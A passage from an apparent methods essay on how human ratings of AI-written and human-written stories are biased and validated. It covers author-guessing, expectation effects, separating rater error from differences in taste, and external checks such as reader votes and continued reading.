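Raters can also guess the author without a label, as the MFA readers may have done. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, so a dislike of machine writing could have both lowered the scores and raised agreement. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the experts attributed Claude's stories to an amateur more often than to an AI, yet those stories passed about as few tests as GPT-4's.

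Expectations about a model also affect ratings, at least when people rate the model itself. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. People who read the overstated description rated the model higher before using it, and the gap narrowed but did not close after three tasks. Changes in their ratings followed how well the model had met their expectations and had almost no relation to the quality of the work they produced with it. A study of story ratings should therefore not tell raters that it is testing a new flagship model.

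### Error or taste

Low agreement is just as ambiguous as high agreement. It may be error, meaning that the story has a certain quality and raters miss it by different amounts because they read carelessly or misunderstand the question. Better instructions, better raters or a larger panel would then help. But the raters may instead be reporting real differences in how the story affects them, in which case their average score may not match any reader's response. Both explanations can be true of the same ratings, so the useful question is how much of the disagreement each accounts for.

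Repeat ratings give the most direct answer. When Ana scores the same stories twice, the differences between her two scores come only from momentary error. When Ana and Ben score the same stories, the differences come from error and taste, once we have subtracted the average gap in severity. Suppose Ana's two sets of scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and hers and Ben's with one of 1.2. Each difference contains the error of two scores, so we halve the variances:

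error = 0.8² / 2 = 0.32

error + taste = 1.2² / 2 = 0.72

Taste therefore accounts for 0.40 of the 0.72, or 56% of the disagreement. The calculation assumes that Ben is as consistent as Ana, so he should rate some stories twice too. It will overstate the share due to taste if the raters remember their first scores.

The same test would have helped explain why the seven students who compared pairs of stories in 2026 agreed little more often than chance. If each student had repeated 85% of their own choices a week later, most of the disagreement would have come from differences in taste, whereas a rate of only 55% would have meant it was mostly noise.

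Stable reader profiles are a second sign of taste. Those seven students seemed to weight the criteria differently, and expert and lay readers have preferred different kinds of writing. But a computer can sort even random ratings into groups. To check a profile, researchers can estimate it from half the stories and see whether it holds for the other half. If a reader prefers spare prose in the odd-numbered stories but not in the even-numbered ones, the profile was probably due to chance.

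Prediction is a stricter test because the two views imply opposite results. Researchers predict a reader's choices on new stories from that reader's own past choices, and then separately from everyone else's choices on the new stories. The other readers' choices should predict better if disagreement is mostly error, since their errors partly cancel, while the reader's own past choices should predict better if it is mostly taste. With seven readers and 60 pairs each, a team could learn from 40 pairs and test on 20. That gives 140 predictions and a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test would detect only a large difference.

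Stable disagreement between raters can still reflect error when they are judging something like satirical intent. Spangher and colleagues cite a study of 332 people who watched the American satirist Stephen Colbert play a parody of a conservative commentator. Whether viewers thought he was sincere depended on their politics. These viewers would probably pass all three tests, since their politics would shape their answers the next day and for the next clip. But Colbert intended the character as satire, so the viewers who thought he was sincere were consistently wrong. It is much harder to say what would count as an error in rating funniness.

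### Checks from outside the ratings

If every rater makes the same mistake, collecting more ratings won't show whether the panel is measuring the right thing. Researchers need evidence other than ratings, such as whether people keep reading a story, return to it later or choose it for publication.

*Art or Artifice?* contains a check of this kind, because editors had already chosen the 12 human-written stories for *The New Yorker*. The experts ranked the magazine's story first in 32 of 36 groups of four, in line with the editors' judgment. But the check was easy, because the other three stories in each group were unselected output from weak models, and lecturers and literary agents probably share many of the editors' standards. The result also doesn't show whether the tests would identify the best of the magazine's own stories.

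Ratings can also be checked against reader votes. In the 2024 UCLA study, Reddit stories with many votes scored higher on all five criteria than those with few. This suggests that the ratings capture something other readers value, but the students read very few human stories, and votes also depend on how many people saw a post.

Baer and colleagues mention that when students wrote two stories or two poems 11 months apart, their creativity ratings were fairly stable. The ratings must therefore reflect something lasting about the writer, although that could be general writing ability rather than creativity.

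People are not necessarily good at predicting what an audience will do. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which 106 people predicted which wording of a tweet would be shared more and were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A panel's engagement scores may be no better at predicting whether other people will read on, but none of these studies measured that directly.

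A team could test fairly cheaply whether engagement scores predict if people keep reading. It could show people the first 300 words of a story and let them either continue or switch to another one, with the same pay either way. If 60% of readers continue stories with high engagement scores and 50% continue those with low scores, about 385 readings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The readers should not be the original raters, who may act to match the scores they gave.

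Recording whether people keep reading is a suitable test of ratings for engagement, although a crude cliffhanger can also keep them reading. A better test for psychological depth would be to offer readers a choice of stories a week later and record which ones they reread. For craft, a magazine could have a panel rate submissions before its editors decide, then compare the scores of accepted and rejected stories. The editors would have to decide without seeing the scores for their decisions to be an independent check.
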